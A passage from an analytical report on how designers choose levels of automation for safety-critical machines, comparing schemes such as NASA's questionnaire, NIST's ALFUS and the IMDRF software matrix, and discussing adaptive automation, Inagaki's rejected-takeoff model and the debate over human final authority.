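An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive applied the exception for time-critical attacks to the defence of manned installations and platforms. The 2023 version also exempts the defence of unmanned vehicles, according to Breaking Defense. This weakens the original justification. The operator has no more time than before, but failing to protect a drone may mean losing only the drone, whereas firing at the wrong aircraft can still kill its crew.

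More recent doctrine applies the argument from speed beyond defence. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. They state that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A defender must respond before an incoming missile hits, but a force that plans a strike can often choose when to carry it out. If its own plan leaves too little time for a person to decide, that is a poor reason for giving the decision to a machine.

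## Schemes that rate the context along with the autonomy

The calculations for the invented infusion pump required error rates, harms and arrival times even for a single function. A spacecraft can have more than a hundred functions, and its designers often have to choose levels before anyone has measured these figures. Several published schemes let designers rate the context by judgment instead. Some of these schemes recommend a level of automation, while others only rate how difficult or serious the task is, so the designer still has to choose the level.

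### A list of factors

The simplest scheme is a list of things to consider. Beer, Fisk and Rogers drew one up for service robots, which assist people at home or at work, in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, the technical report on which they based their 2014 article. They start from what a robot should do, and to what extent, rather than what it can do. The designer considers the task and its environment, chooses a level on a ten-point scale, and then checks the choice against other variables such as trust, workload and reliability.

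The task variables are criticality, accountability and the environment. Criticality is how much depends on doing the task properly, and accountability is who answers for the result. For the invented pump, criticality is high because a patient could die. If the hospital holds the nurse accountable for needless stops, it also has to give her a chance to prevent them, which counts against level 7. The environment includes the noise on the ward and the distance between rooms.

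These factors do not determine a level of automation by themselves. High criticality could be a reason to keep the nurse in charge, because the pump may be wrong, or to let the pump act, because the nurse may be late. Time is not listed separately among the task variables, so a designer has to remember to consider it. The factors have no scores, and two designers could consider all of them carefully and still choose different levels.

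### A questionnaire that recommends a level

NASA engineers wanted a more definite way to choose the level of autonomy for a planned spaceplane. In some emergencies it had to be able to launch, meet another spacecraft and land without human intervention, and some decisions that affected the crew's survival would be made in a fraction of a second. The engineers found no existing method for choosing a level during design, so they developed their own, which they describe in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003).

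They assign each function to one of four steps: observe, orient, decide or act. The terms come from John Boyd's model of military decision-making and correspond roughly to acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each step has its own eight-level scale. The table paraphrases the scales for the last two steps.

| Level | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person ranks the options without help | Only the person can act |
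| 2 | The person ranks them and can use the computer as a tool | The person acts, with the computer as a backup |
| 3 | Both rank them, and the person's ranking has priority | The computer acts once the person approves |
| 4 | Both rank them, and the computer's ranking has priority | The computer acts unless the person vetoes within a preset time |
| 5 | The computer ranks them and shows all the results with reasons | The computer acts unless the person vetoes within a time that depends on the context |
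| 6 | The computer shows a shorter list with reasons | The computer acts, informs the person and allows an override afterwards |
| 7 | The computer shows a shorter list without reasons | The same, but the computer informs the person only if the context requires it |
| 8 | The computer shows nothing | The computer acts and allows no interaction |

Levels 4 and 5 for acting both correspond to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but level 5 would let the hypothetical pump adjust its countdown to the patient. Neither the two definitions nor Sheridan and Verplank's scale specifies how long the veto window lasts.

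To find the level for a function, the designer follows these steps:

1. Assign the function to observe, orient, decide or act.
2. Answer a questionnaire of 35 questions, mostly on a five-point scale from low to high.
3. Let the spreadsheet weight the answers and calculate two limits. The trust limit is the highest level that people would trust, and the cost/benefit limit is the level with the best balance of costs and benefits.
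4. Take the lower limit and look it up on the scale for that step.
5. If the result is too low, work on whatever is holding it down. Tests and training can raise the trust limit, while lower costs or greater benefits can raise the other.

A few of the questions, shortened here, show how harm and time enter the result.

| Question | Limit it affects | Subject | Effect on the level |
|---|---|---|---|
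| How much time is available to perform the function? | Cost/benefit | Time | Less time raises it |
| How critical is the function to crew safety? | Cost/benefit | Harm | Not stated |
| How critical is it to vehicle safety? | Cost/benefit | Harm | Not stated |
| How well can the function handle unforeseen scenarios? | Trust | Time, indirectly | Less time lowers it |
| Does the function need an override? | Trust | Authority | "Yes" caps it |
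| How mundane is the function? | Cost/benefit | Boredom | More mundane raises it |

A high answer favours more automation on some questions and less on others, which makes it harder for users to steer the questionnaire towards a result they already want. But Proud and colleagues don't publish the weights, so outsiders can't check how much crew safety counts compared with, for example, the expected number of lines of code. They also don't state whether high criticality raises or lowers the level. Both criticality questions are in the cost/benefit half, which suggests that Proud and colleagues think automation brings more benefit when a function is critical.

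Time affects the two limits in opposite directions. If a function must respond in milliseconds, no person could do it, so the cost/benefit limit rises. But during ascent, ground controllers may also have too little time to solve a problem that the designers did not foresee. The software then has to cover more cases in advance, which is harder, so the trust limit falls. It is sensible that the questionnaire includes both effects, but the user sees only the two totals and can't tell how much of each is due to time.

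The team tried the method on 137 functions. Two that differ mainly in urgency show the effect of time clearly. Issuing time-critical commands during ascent had a trust limit of 6.25 and a cost/benefit limit of 6.63, so the result was 6.25. For commands that were not time-critical, the limits were 6.04 and 5.00, so the result was 5.00. On the scale for acting, this is roughly the difference between an override after the action and a veto before it.

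Urgency usually had less influence, because it raises only the cost/benefit limit, and the method uses the lower of that limit and the trust limit. The trust limit was lower for 21 of the 23 functions in ascent, the phase with the least time. In orbit, where there is usually more time, the cost/benefit limit was lower for 23 of the 33 functions. Watching for the need to abort on the launch pad had one of the highest cost/benefit limits, 7.38, but its trust limit was 4.00, so its result was 4.00. Almost every other observing function also had a trust limit of exactly 4.00, which suggests that this limit depended more on the scaling than on the answers.

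Taking the lower limit is cautious only if less automation is safer. A hospital might use the questionnaire for the invented pump and get a trust limit of 3 and a cost/benefit limit of 6. It would then choose level 3, at which the pump waits for approval, even though this design had the highest expected loss when the nurse was often late. The method gives the hospital a reason to build trust through tests and training, but the hospital would use the more dangerous design until that succeeds.

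Proud and colleagues report that ascent functions tended to have higher levels than those in other phases, as they expected. This is weak support for the method, because one of the questions asks directly about the time available. Proud and colleagues had not yet calibrated the calculation, so a result of 5 did not necessarily correspond to level 5 on the scale, and they considered the results useful mainly for comparing functions. NASA later called the tool the Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool, the name used in *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions*, a thesis on the planned Crew Exploration Vehicle.

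### Sorting the actions

NASA's levels are also useful without the questionnaire. Van Tuijn and colleagues adopted them in 2026 for their fleet of uncrewed naval boats, but chose the levels by discussing designs with experts and sorting the boats' actions by how sensitive they were. A designer could apply their mixed design to another system as follows:

1. Choose a level for each of the four steps. The boats gather, filter and interpret information at level 6, but the operator can still look at the unfiltered data. For deciding, the boats rank the possible actions and give reasons at level 4, and the operator can add others.
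2. Sort the actions into routine ones and those that are safety-critical or could escalate a conflict.
3. Let the system carry out routine actions at level 6. For the others, use level 4, which gives the operator a veto window.
4. Set these modes before the mission, and lock the most critical actions so that nobody can switch them to automatic execution while it is under way.

This method includes harm in step 2, but only as a choice between two groups. It has no rating for time and no step in which the designer compares the countdown with the time the operator needs to respond. A manoeuvre to avoid a collision, for example, is both safety-critical and urgent. The countdown has to end before the collision becomes unavoidable, but an operator supervising several boats may need longer than that to respond.

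Stopping the drug is clearly safety-critical for the invented pump, so the method leads to a veto window, which is also the design with the lowest expected loss on the busy ward. The agreement is partly luck, because the method would also lead to a veto window for a safety-critical action that could wait an hour.

Van Tuijn and colleagues also label each level by the person's place in the decision loop. At level 4 the operator is "in the loop", meaning actively involved, and at level 5 "on the loop", meaning supervising and able to intervene. But at both levels the system goes ahead if nobody responds in time, so the label "in the loop" can mislead a reviewer in the same way as the name "human-approved execution". The researchers list confusion about the current mode as a possible disadvantage of their design and state that its claimed benefits still need a full evaluation.

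### Scoring the mission and its surroundings

The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the example of a washing machine to explain why it is not enough to rate how little a machine depends on people. A washing machine runs a whole cycle without help, yet few people would call it highly autonomous. NIST sponsored a working group of government laboratories, users and contractors to develop ALFUS for vehicles and other machines with no operator aboard.

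ALFUS has three ratings:

- **Human independence** covers how much the machine does without an operator. One measure is the share of the mission during which an operator intervenes, so six minutes of intervention in an hour would be 10%. Another is the share of the plan that people prepare in advance.
- **Mission complexity** covers features such as the number of subtasks, the precision required and the need to work with other machines.
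- **Environmental complexity** covers features such as terrain, weather, obstacles and how quickly the surroundings change.

For environmental complexity, NIST proposes a "solution ratio":

environmental complexity = number of possible choices ÷ number of correct choices

In a flat, empty field, every direction a robot could take may be acceptable, so the ratio is 1. If only two of eight directions lead to the goal, the ratio is 4. If none does, the complexity is infinite. The ratio does not reflect how hard it is to carry out a correct choice. A robot on a bridge may have only one way to go, and that way is correct, so the ratio is 1 even if the bridge is barely wider than the robot. The working group therefore suggested recording the level of difficulty as well.

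To use the framework, an evaluator breaks the mission into tasks, scores the machine on the measures under each heading and calculates a weighted average for each heading. The evaluator then compares the three averages with what the mission requires. NIST suggests that the risk of a mission increases with the gap between the capabilities it requires and those the machine has. The comparison helps a buyer decide whether a machine can carry out a particular mission. It doesn't show whether a person should approve the machine's actions, because a machine that does a task well may still be dangerous on the rare occasions when it fails.

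NIST's scheme includes both harm and time, but they are hard to pick out in the scores. NIST lists a mission's time limit and risks among the many factors that make the mission complex, along with rules of engagement and limited battery power. It also leaves open whether safety belongs under mission complexity or environmental complexity. The two categories overlap in other ways too, so an evaluator could count the same difficulty twice.

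The working group recognised that a robot with poor perception cannot carry out a complex mission, however good its tactics are, so the lower of its perception and tactics scores would be a better guide than their average. The group also considered averaging the three ratings into one number, but thought the result would probably be too simple. NIST notes that the steps between levels of autonomy may be unequal and partly subjective, and that evaluators can disagree about an operator's workload.

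### Crossing the software's role with the patient's condition

In *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published a matrix for categorizing medical software. The user selects a row for the seriousness of the patient's situation and a column for the role of the software's information, then reads off a category from I to IV, with no averaging. Category IV software has the highest impact on patients or public health.

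| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software "drives" clinical management if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by helping a doctor make a diagnosis. It only "informs" if its information will not trigger action immediately or in the near term. The IMDRF also treats a serious situation as critical if people without medical training use the software with no specialist to support them.

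A need for timely action can put software in Category IV but is not required. A situation is critical if "accurate and/or timely" diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death or other severe harm, so the need for accuracy alone can make a situation critical. IMDRF describes such conditions as "sometimes time critical". Software that distinguishes between two types of stroke is in Category IV, and each minute of delay matters for those patients. Software that diagnoses whether a skin lesion is malignant is also in Category IV, although the patient usually has days or weeks to start treatment.

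Time helps separate critical situations from serious ones. One of IMDRF's examples is a phone app that listens for interrupted breathing during sleep and wakes the sleeper with a tone. IMDRF puts this app in Category III because the condition does not normally require urgent intervention. IMDRF also connects urgency with the user's ability to check the software, since someone with more time has a better chance of noticing a wrong recommendation.

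Urgency also affects the choice of column, because software that treats or diagnoses leads to action immediately or soon. Urgency can therefore raise the category twice, through the patient's situation and through the software's role. This is reasonable if the category determines how closely someone should examine the software, but it would be a mistake to use the category as a limit on automation. A hospital that required a person's approval for everything in Category IV would require it in many of the cases where there is the least time to give it.

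The matrix is still current. The US Food and Drug Administration reproduces it in *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, and IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device Working Group Update* (2026) lists the 2014 document among the group's publications. The matrix excludes software that drives or controls a hardware device, so it would not cover the software that stops the invented pump's infusion. It would cover an app on the nurse's phone that analysed the patient's breathing independently.

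A newer document fills this gap. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the matrix and also covers software inside hardware devices. It has four degrees of autonomy, which can be matched to the pump:

- **Non-autonomous:** a person considers the output when deciding what to do. This fits level 5.
- **Supervised:** the output takes effect without approval, but a person supervises and can intervene. This fits level 6.
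- **Conditionally autonomous:** the output takes effect without a person only in certain cases. A pump that stopped the drug by itself only when breathing was extremely slow would fit here.
- **Autonomous:** the output takes effect without any intervention by a person.

Under the 2025 document, a manufacturer considers separately whether the software's output could lead to death or irreversible deterioration and whether the user has adequate time to review the basis for that output. IMDRF says there is no broad agreement on how to estimate the probability of a software failure. It suggests assuming that the failure will happen and then, if possible, estimating the probability of harm from other factors. For the pump, the manufacturer could assume that the software gives a false alarm and estimate how often the nurse would fail to cancel the stop.

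IMDRF does not turn the answers into a score and warns manufacturers not to use its considerations as a checklist. The factors depend on one another and their weights can vary by device, so the document has no single correct category for each device. This avoids false precision but leaves the hospital without a rule for choosing between level 5 and level 6. IMDRF (2026) was still tracking in August 2026 which regulators had implemented the newer document.

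### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Result | Is harm rated? | Is time rated? | How are the factors combined? | Have raters' answers been compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task factors for service robots | A level from a ten-point scale, chosen by the designer | As criticality, without a score | Not separately | Listed | No test reported |
| NASA questionnaire | A level from 1 to 8 for each function | Two questions on criticality | One direct question and one indirect effect | Weighted scores, then the lower of two limits | No test reported; the team proposed averaging several users |
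| Mixed design for naval boats | A level for each step and kind of action | Two groups of actions | No | Sorted, without arithmetic | No; four experts judged the interfaces |
| ALFUS | Three scores | Within mission complexity | Within mission complexity | Weighted averages | No test reported |
| IMDRF matrix, 2014 | A category from I to IV | Through the patient's situation | Through the situation and the software's role | Looked up in a table | No test reported |
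| IMDRF considerations, 2025 | A description of the software and its risks | By severity | As a question | Listed | No test reported |

The lack of tests of agreement between raters matters because every scheme depends on judgment. One of IMDRF's examples for the matrix shows how raters could disagree. It puts software that predicts a person's risk of stroke or heart disease in Category II because the software informs decisions in a critical situation. But the explanation describes the condition as not normally time critical, which is part of the definition of a serious situation. A rater who kept the "informing" role but rated the situation as serious would put the software in Category I.

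A hospital could check agreement itself by having two people rate the same 40 products separately. If they choose the same category for 28 of them, they agree on 70%. But if they would agree on 40% just by chance, the figure is less impressive than it looks. Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.5

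The two raters have therefore achieved half of the possible improvement over chance. Low agreement would show that the result depends heavily on the rater. High agreement would not prove that the categories are right, since both raters could make the same mistake.

Averaging several users' answers, as Proud and colleagues proposed, can hide disagreement between them. One engineer's answers might lead to level 3 for acting, which requires approval before every action, while another's lead to level 7, which allows the computer to act without reporting it afterwards. The average is level 5, which gives the user a limited time to veto an action, and neither engineer's answers supported that. It would be better to find out why their answers differed.

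### What goes wrong when scores are combined

Most ratings in these schemes are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the distance between them. A harm score of 4 is worse than a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding or averaging such scores treats the distances as known.

Relabelling the scores can change which function has the higher total, even if the order of the scores stays the same. For example, two functions are scored from 1 to 4 for the harm they could cause and for the difficulty of their surroundings. The first scores 4 for harm and 1 for difficulty, and the second scores 3 for both. The totals are 5 and 6, so the second function seems to need more caution. A team might reasonably relabel the top harm score as 10, because the worst harm is a death and the next worst is a short hospital stay. The totals are then 11 and 6, so the first function seems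 to need more caution.

The ranking also reverses when the scores are multiplied, since the products are 4 and 9 with the original labels and 10 and 9 with the new ones. None of the schemes in the table multiplies its scores, but many organisations do in their own risk assessments. The expected-loss comparison can multiply harm by probability because its harms are quantities on a common scale, on which 100 units are 20 times as bad as 5.

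The NASA method takes the lower of two scores, which requires less information about the distances between scores. The two scales must still match, so that a 4 for trust means the same level of automation as a 4 for cost and benefit. The lack of calibration between them is therefore a serious weakness.

Combining harm and urgency causes a different problem, because they often affect the suitable level in opposite ways. Great harm from a wrong action is a reason for less automation, while urgency is a reason for more. Suppose a designer scores harm and urgency from 1 to 5, starts at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, subtracts the harm score and adds the urgency score. An office computer with an update to install scores 1 on each, and the invented pump on the night ward scores 5 on each, so both end up at level 5, where the machine waits for approval before acting. Waiting is fine for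 the update, but the patient could die before the nurse arrives.

If harm and urgency both add to a single score for complexity, as they can in ALFUS, different cases can get the same score. Deleting a hospital's archived records could do great harm but can wait, so it might score 5 for harm and 1 for urgency. Adjusting a camera as the light changes is almost harmless but has to happen at once, so it might score 1 for harm and 5 for urgency. Both average 3, even though only the deletion needs a person's approval.

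None of these schemes rates the harm of acting wrongly separately from the harm of failing to act. A single harm score also combines the two, even though urgency justifies more automation only when failing to act is harmful.

A designer can keep these factors separate with a table like the one below, which gives the highest level allowed on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for each combination of them.

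| | The person nearly always has enough time | The person is often late |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong action is much worse than a missed one | Level 5 | Level 5 |
| A missed action is much worse than a wrong one | Level 6 | Level 6, or level 7 if there is no time for a useful veto |

The table is a starting point for functions without measured error rates, provided the machine detects problems reasonably well. It does not cover cases where both errors would be catastrophic. The invented pump on the busy ward belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. The nurse arrives in time for 70% of alarms, so a veto is still useful and the ceiling is level 6.

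## Moving authority between person and machine during operation

The ceiling for the invented infusion pump depends on whether the nurse is often late, and that can change within a shift. She may be at the bedside in the afternoon but covering the whole ward alone at three in the morning. Adaptive automation changes the level of automation during operation, according to stated criteria, so the division of work can follow such changes.

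Without criteria for when to transfer it, authority can move at a bad moment. Inagaki describes a crew who had set up an automatic landing when a strong wind forced air traffic control to send them to the opposite end of the runway. That end had no equipment for automatic landings, so the pilots had to disengage the autopilot and fly the approach by hand, over mountains and with little time. The change gave them more to do when they were busiest. Inagaki calls this transfer of control dynamic but not adaptive, because no rule about safety, performance or workload prompted it.

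### Three kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a critical event, which leaves a person too little time to cope. Inagaki gives as examples a car ahead stopping suddenly, an engine failing during takeoff and the coolant in a reactor ceasing to circulate. When the system detects such an event, it changes the level of automation in one of three ways. Under "emergency logic", the machine acts without asking, at level 7 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Under "executive logic", it prepares everything but waits for approval, at level 5. The third version automates the less important parts of the job so the person can concentrate on the rest.

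Critical-event triggers are easy to build into a system because the designer only has to define the events and a way to detect them. But the trigger is the same whoever is on duty, even though an event that overwhelms a new nurse may be routine for an experienced one.

A measurement trigger responds to the person instead. The system estimates workload from signs such as heart rate, pupil size or errors, then takes over work when the load is too high and returns it when the load is too low. Heart rate and pupil size are especially useful in monitoring jobs, where people do little that a computer could measure. However, operators may dislike constant surveillance, and sensors can be expensive or react to trivial fluctuations. Performance may also have dropped already by the time the system detects a problem. A threshold set for the average operator does not suit someone with capacity to spare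 or someone already at their limit. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, which describes a testbed for collaboration between pilots and AI, likewise argues that systems should adapt to individual operators, who should be involved from the design phase.

A model of the operator can predict overload. Some models compare a person's actions with known plans to infer what they intend. Others treat tasks as customers in a queue and calculate when the person will fall behind. Still others check whether two tasks compete for the same mental resource, such as verbal processing. Inagaki cites an experiment by Kaber and Riley (1999) in which worsening performance on a secondary task served as an early sign of trouble, and help triggered by that sign benefited the main task. However, a good model of a person is hard to build, and a poor one will change the level of automation at the wrong time.

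For the invented pump, a second alarm elsewhere on the ward could be a critical event. A series of slow responses would be a measurement, and a forecast based on staffing and the number of patients just out of surgery would be a model. In his 2018 introduction, Inagaki identifies critical events and measurements as the triggers with practical value.

### The modes of the Aegis system

Aegis, a naval system that defends ships against air and missile attack, shows how one machine can operate at several levels. A small set of rules determines how it operates in combat. Inagaki, drawing on a 1992 report by Parasuraman and others, lists three modes:

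- **Manual:** the operator controls the system fully.
- **Automatic special:** the system prepares the weapon automatically, but the operator has to press the fire button.
- **Fully automated:** the system carries out defensive actions without the operator, who may be unable to complete them in time.

The middle mode resembles level 5, because nothing happens unless a person acts. The fully automated mode is at level 7 or higher if the operator has no chance to veto. A rule for switching modes needs to depend on how likely a mistaken target is as well as how fast the threat is approaching.

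Having an operator control the fire button prevents few mistakes if the operator is prone to automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines this bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system.

### Inagaki's model of the rejected takeoff

The decision whether to abort a takeoff shows how quickly the answer to whether the pilot or the machine should have authority can change, sometimes within seconds. Suppose an engine alert sounds while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. Under the standard rule, the pilots should stop if the aircraft is below a decision speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. Once the aircraft has reached V1, they should take off and make an emergency landing, because stopping could take it off the end of the runway.

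The rule is simple, but the pilots have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to stop. A burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble engine failure. In *Flying* magazine's *Rejected Takeoffs Reconsidered*, an airline pilot describes hesitating during a low-speed rejected takeoff because he was trying to diagnose the problem.

Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) explain that the expected-value method considered only how accurate the person and the machine were, whereas Inagaki's analysis also considers whether they can respond in time. Inagaki (2005) sets out the assumptions in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*. An engine-failure alert may be correct or false, and the pilot may judge it correct, judge it false or hesitate. A hesitating pilot follows either a trustful policy, treating the engine as failed, or a distrustful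 policy, treating it as working.

The cost of a wrong or late decision, Z, depends on what follows. The aircraft may take off when it should have stopped, and then have to dump fuel and make an emergency landing. It may stop unnecessarily, or it may try to stop after V1 and overrun the runway. The model compares the conditional expected loss, which is the average cost once an alert has sounded:

L = E[Z | engine failure alert]

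Since the alert is either correct or false, the loss can be split into two parts:

L = P(correct | alert) × E[Z | correct alert] + P(false | alert) × E[Z | false alert]

Inagaki compares L for an automated system, a trustful pilot and a distrustful pilot at four moments.

| When the alert sounds | Who can begin to stop before V1 | Order of expected losses | Who should have authority |
|---|---|---|---|
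| Far below V1 | The pilot or the computer | Distrustful pilot ≤ trustful pilot ≤ computer | Pilot |
| Below V1 but near it | The computer, or a pilot who does not hesitate | Distrustful pilot ≤ trustful pilot; the computer's place varies | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1 | Only the computer | Distrustful pilot ≤ trustful pilot; the computer's place varies | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1, but slightly later | Nobody | Computer ≤ distrustful pilot ≤ trustful pilot | Computer |

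Some invented figures show why the order can reverse. Suppose 60% of alerts are correct. Taking off with a failed engine costs 5 units, an unnecessary stop costs 1 and an overrun costs 100. Far below V1, the computer stops at every alert. The pilot recognises three-quarters of the false alerts but wrongly dismisses 2% of the correct ones:

computer: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

pilot: 0.6 × 0.02 × 5 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.16

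When it is too late for anyone to stop safely, the computer continues the takeoff every time. A trustful pilot who hesitates at 10% of alerts, whether correct or false, tries to stop in those cases and overruns:

computer: 0.6 × 5 = 3.0

trustful pilot: 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 100 = 12.7

If a distrustful pilot hesitates equally often, the takeoff continues and the loss is 3.0, the same as the computer's. The pilot's advantage at low speed therefore depends on good judgment. With these figures, a pilot who dismissed more than 10% of the correct alerts would do worse than the computer even far below V1. Inagaki's ordering holds under the assumptions of his model, so a designer would still need to check the error rates of real pilots and sensors.

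The third row of the table is a reason not to give authority to whichever party is faster. Only the computer can begin to stop before V1, yet it does not always have the lower expected loss. A likely reason is that a computer that obeys every alert also makes high-speed stops for false ones.

Inagaki concluded in his original paper on the model that authority over the decision should change with the situation, so that the decision is neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. He argued that if the pilot is to keep authority throughout, the warning display has to change.

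### Whether a better display is enough

An "engine failure" message calls for aborting the takeoff before V1 but continuing it after V1, and the pilot has to work out which applies. A display that showed "Go" or "Abort" would remove that step. In the model, it would also make all three expected losses in the last row of the table equal, so the computer would no longer have an advantage there.

Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found in an experiment that such messages worked better than a conventional display. They also tested whether the messages were enough, using a simulator of a two-engine aircraft and varying the display, the moment of the alert and who had authority. In one mode the pilot always decided. In the other, the computer could take over and continue the takeoff if it judged that the pilot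 could no longer begin to stop before V1.

The explicit messages improved decisions, but some overruns still occurred when the pilot had full authority. None occurred when the computer could take over. This supports the claim that a better display alone is not enough, since people given the right instruction sometimes acted wrongly or too late. The absence of overruns with computer takeover is not surprising, because a mode that prevents late stops will prevent most overruns. It is harder to determine how often a real computer would continue a takeoff that the pilot was right to abandon, for example because the aircraft could not fly.

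Airlines have reduced the problem without giving the whole decision to a computer. The insurance broker Gallagher (2026) attributes a dramatic fall in these overruns to training that makes pilots more inclined to continue, and to automated stopping, including automatic brakes with a rejected-takeoff setting. An insurer's article is weaker evidence than an accident study, but it describes a plausible alternative, which is to automate the acting stage and simplify the decision. Some risk remains, however. The Honourable Company of Air Pilots' *Safety Briefing Note 17 Rejected Takeoffs* describes a Boeing 737 captain who took control and stopped above V1 in 2020 because of windshear, although company procedures excluded this as a reason to stop.

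### The dispute over final authority

The takeoff result conflicts with a principle of human-centred automation, which Inagaki attributes to Woods (1989) and Billings (1997), that a person must always have final authority over the automation. There are good reasons for the principle. Computers fail, and having to watch for wrong transfers of authority adds to the operator's work. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, also notes that designers cannot foresee every event in a system's lifetime, so people have to deal with the unforeseen ones. Inagaki (1998) points out that a machine that acts only on instruction is easier to follow, whereas one that can act by itself may compensate for human errors but risks leaving people unaware of what is happening.

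Another reason is that, under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is legally responsible for the flight however much automation is in use. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett argues that a person can delegate authority to automation and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. If a computer takes authority by itself, the pilot may have to answer for a decision that somebody else programmed.

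Critics of the principle reply that people may be least able to use their authority when they most need help. Rouse argued in 1988 that someone with enough capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) adds that it may be unwise to blame an operator who had full authority but far too little time.

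They compare a car that warns an inattentive driver with one that brakes by itself. When the situation is unsafe and the driver is doing nothing, the probabilities of preventing an accident are:

warning: P(car detects danger) × P(car detects inaction) × P(driver acts on the warning)

automatic braking: P(car detects danger) × P(car detects inaction)

If the car detects 95% of dangers and 98% of cases of inaction, and 80% of warned drivers respond properly, a warning prevents about 74% of these accidents and automatic braking about 93%. The share of warned drivers who respond properly can never exceed 100%, so braking is always at least as effective. Braking can also begin later than a warning, because the car doesn't have to allow time for the driver to react, and the extra time may help it avoid false detections.

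This does not prove that automatic braking is better overall. The two designs respond wrongly to safe situations equally often, but a false warning is annoying, while sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Inagaki and Sheridan recognise this risk but do not include it in the comparison. A designer has to weigh it against the accidents that automatic braking prevents, as in the expected-value method.

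Whether people accept automatic action also depends on what it does. In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted a car that braked when they had failed to, but were less willing to accept one that blocked a lane change, although blocking prevented more accidents than a warning did. A softer design makes the steering wheel stiffer but lets the driver push through. The driver keeps final authority, but some accidents still happen when drivers override a correct intervention.

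Experiments on who should start the automation have also had mixed results. Inagaki reviews work by Hancock and colleagues in which people managed resources more efficiently if they decided when to automate a tracking task. In other experiments, by Harris and colleagues, automation helped more if the computer started it when workload changed suddenly, and tired people were less likely to switch on automation that would have helped them. The principle therefore looks soundest when the person is alert and changes come slowly, and weakest in sudden emergencies.

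As a compromise, people can exercise their authority in advance. Inagaki argues that automation may take a life-saving action without being told to at the time if the operator approved such actions beforehand. A pilot could agree before takeoff that the computer will prevent any stop after a certain point. The pilot still makes a decision, but has to make it before knowing the circumstances. The approval would mean little if the pilot did not understand the rule or could not refuse it.

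### Surprises and conflicting intentions

Each time authority moves between the person and the machine, either can fail to account for what the other is doing. When the machine then behaves in a way the operator does not expect, human factors engineers call it an automation surprise. Several accidents involving conventional automation show how this happens. Adaptive automation creates more opportunities for the same confusion because it adds changes of mode.

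In 1994, an Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse during a test flight. Inagaki explains that when both engines were working and the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet per minute, the autopilot calculated how to level off at 2,000 feet. The crew then reduced one engine to idle to simulate a failure, and the aircraft could climb at only 2,000 feet per minute. The autopilot kept raising the nose to achieve the climb it had calculated. The pilots had not noticed its change of mode and could not understand its behaviour, and the captain disconnected it too late.

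At Nagoya in the same year, the pilot of an Airbus A300 unintentionally selected the go-around mode, in which the autopilot abandons the landing and climbs. He knew the mode was on but did not cancel it correctly, and continued trying to land. He pushed the nose down with one control surface while the autopilot pushed it up with another. Each input increased to counter the other, until the aircraft stalled and crashed. Besides knowing which mode is on, a person needs a way to take back authority that works with what people are likely to do under stress, such as pushing hard on the controls.

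Inagaki's lane-keeping example shows how the level chosen for a transfer affects the risk of surprise. Suppose a car detects that its driver has stopped steering actively and seems drowsy, and tries to return the steering to the driver:

| Level of the transfer | What the car does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests that the driver seems bored | The driver ignores or misses the message |
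| 5 | Offers to return the steering | If the driver does not reply, the car keeps steering |
| 6 | Announces that it will return the steering in a few seconds | A driver who is too slow to refuse has to steer |
| 7 | Stops steering, then informs the driver | The driver may be unprepared |
| 8 or higher | Stops steering without informing the driver | The driver may expect the car to stay in its lane |

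A higher level of automation usually ensures that something happens when the person does not respond. When the machine is handing work back to the person, as in a Level 3 takeover, a higher level makes matters worse because the person may be asleep. Inagaki warns that machine-initiated transfers to a person do not always succeed. A designer should therefore set separate levels for taking authority from a person and for returning it.

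### Frequent switching and trust

If a trigger has a single threshold, small changes around it can make authority switch back and forth. Suppose a system takes over a task when the person's estimated workload exceeds 70 on a 100-point scale. This lowers the workload to 65, so the system returns the task, the workload rises and the cycle repeats. Two thresholds can prevent this. The system might take over at 70 but return the task only when the workload is below 50 and a minimum time has passed.

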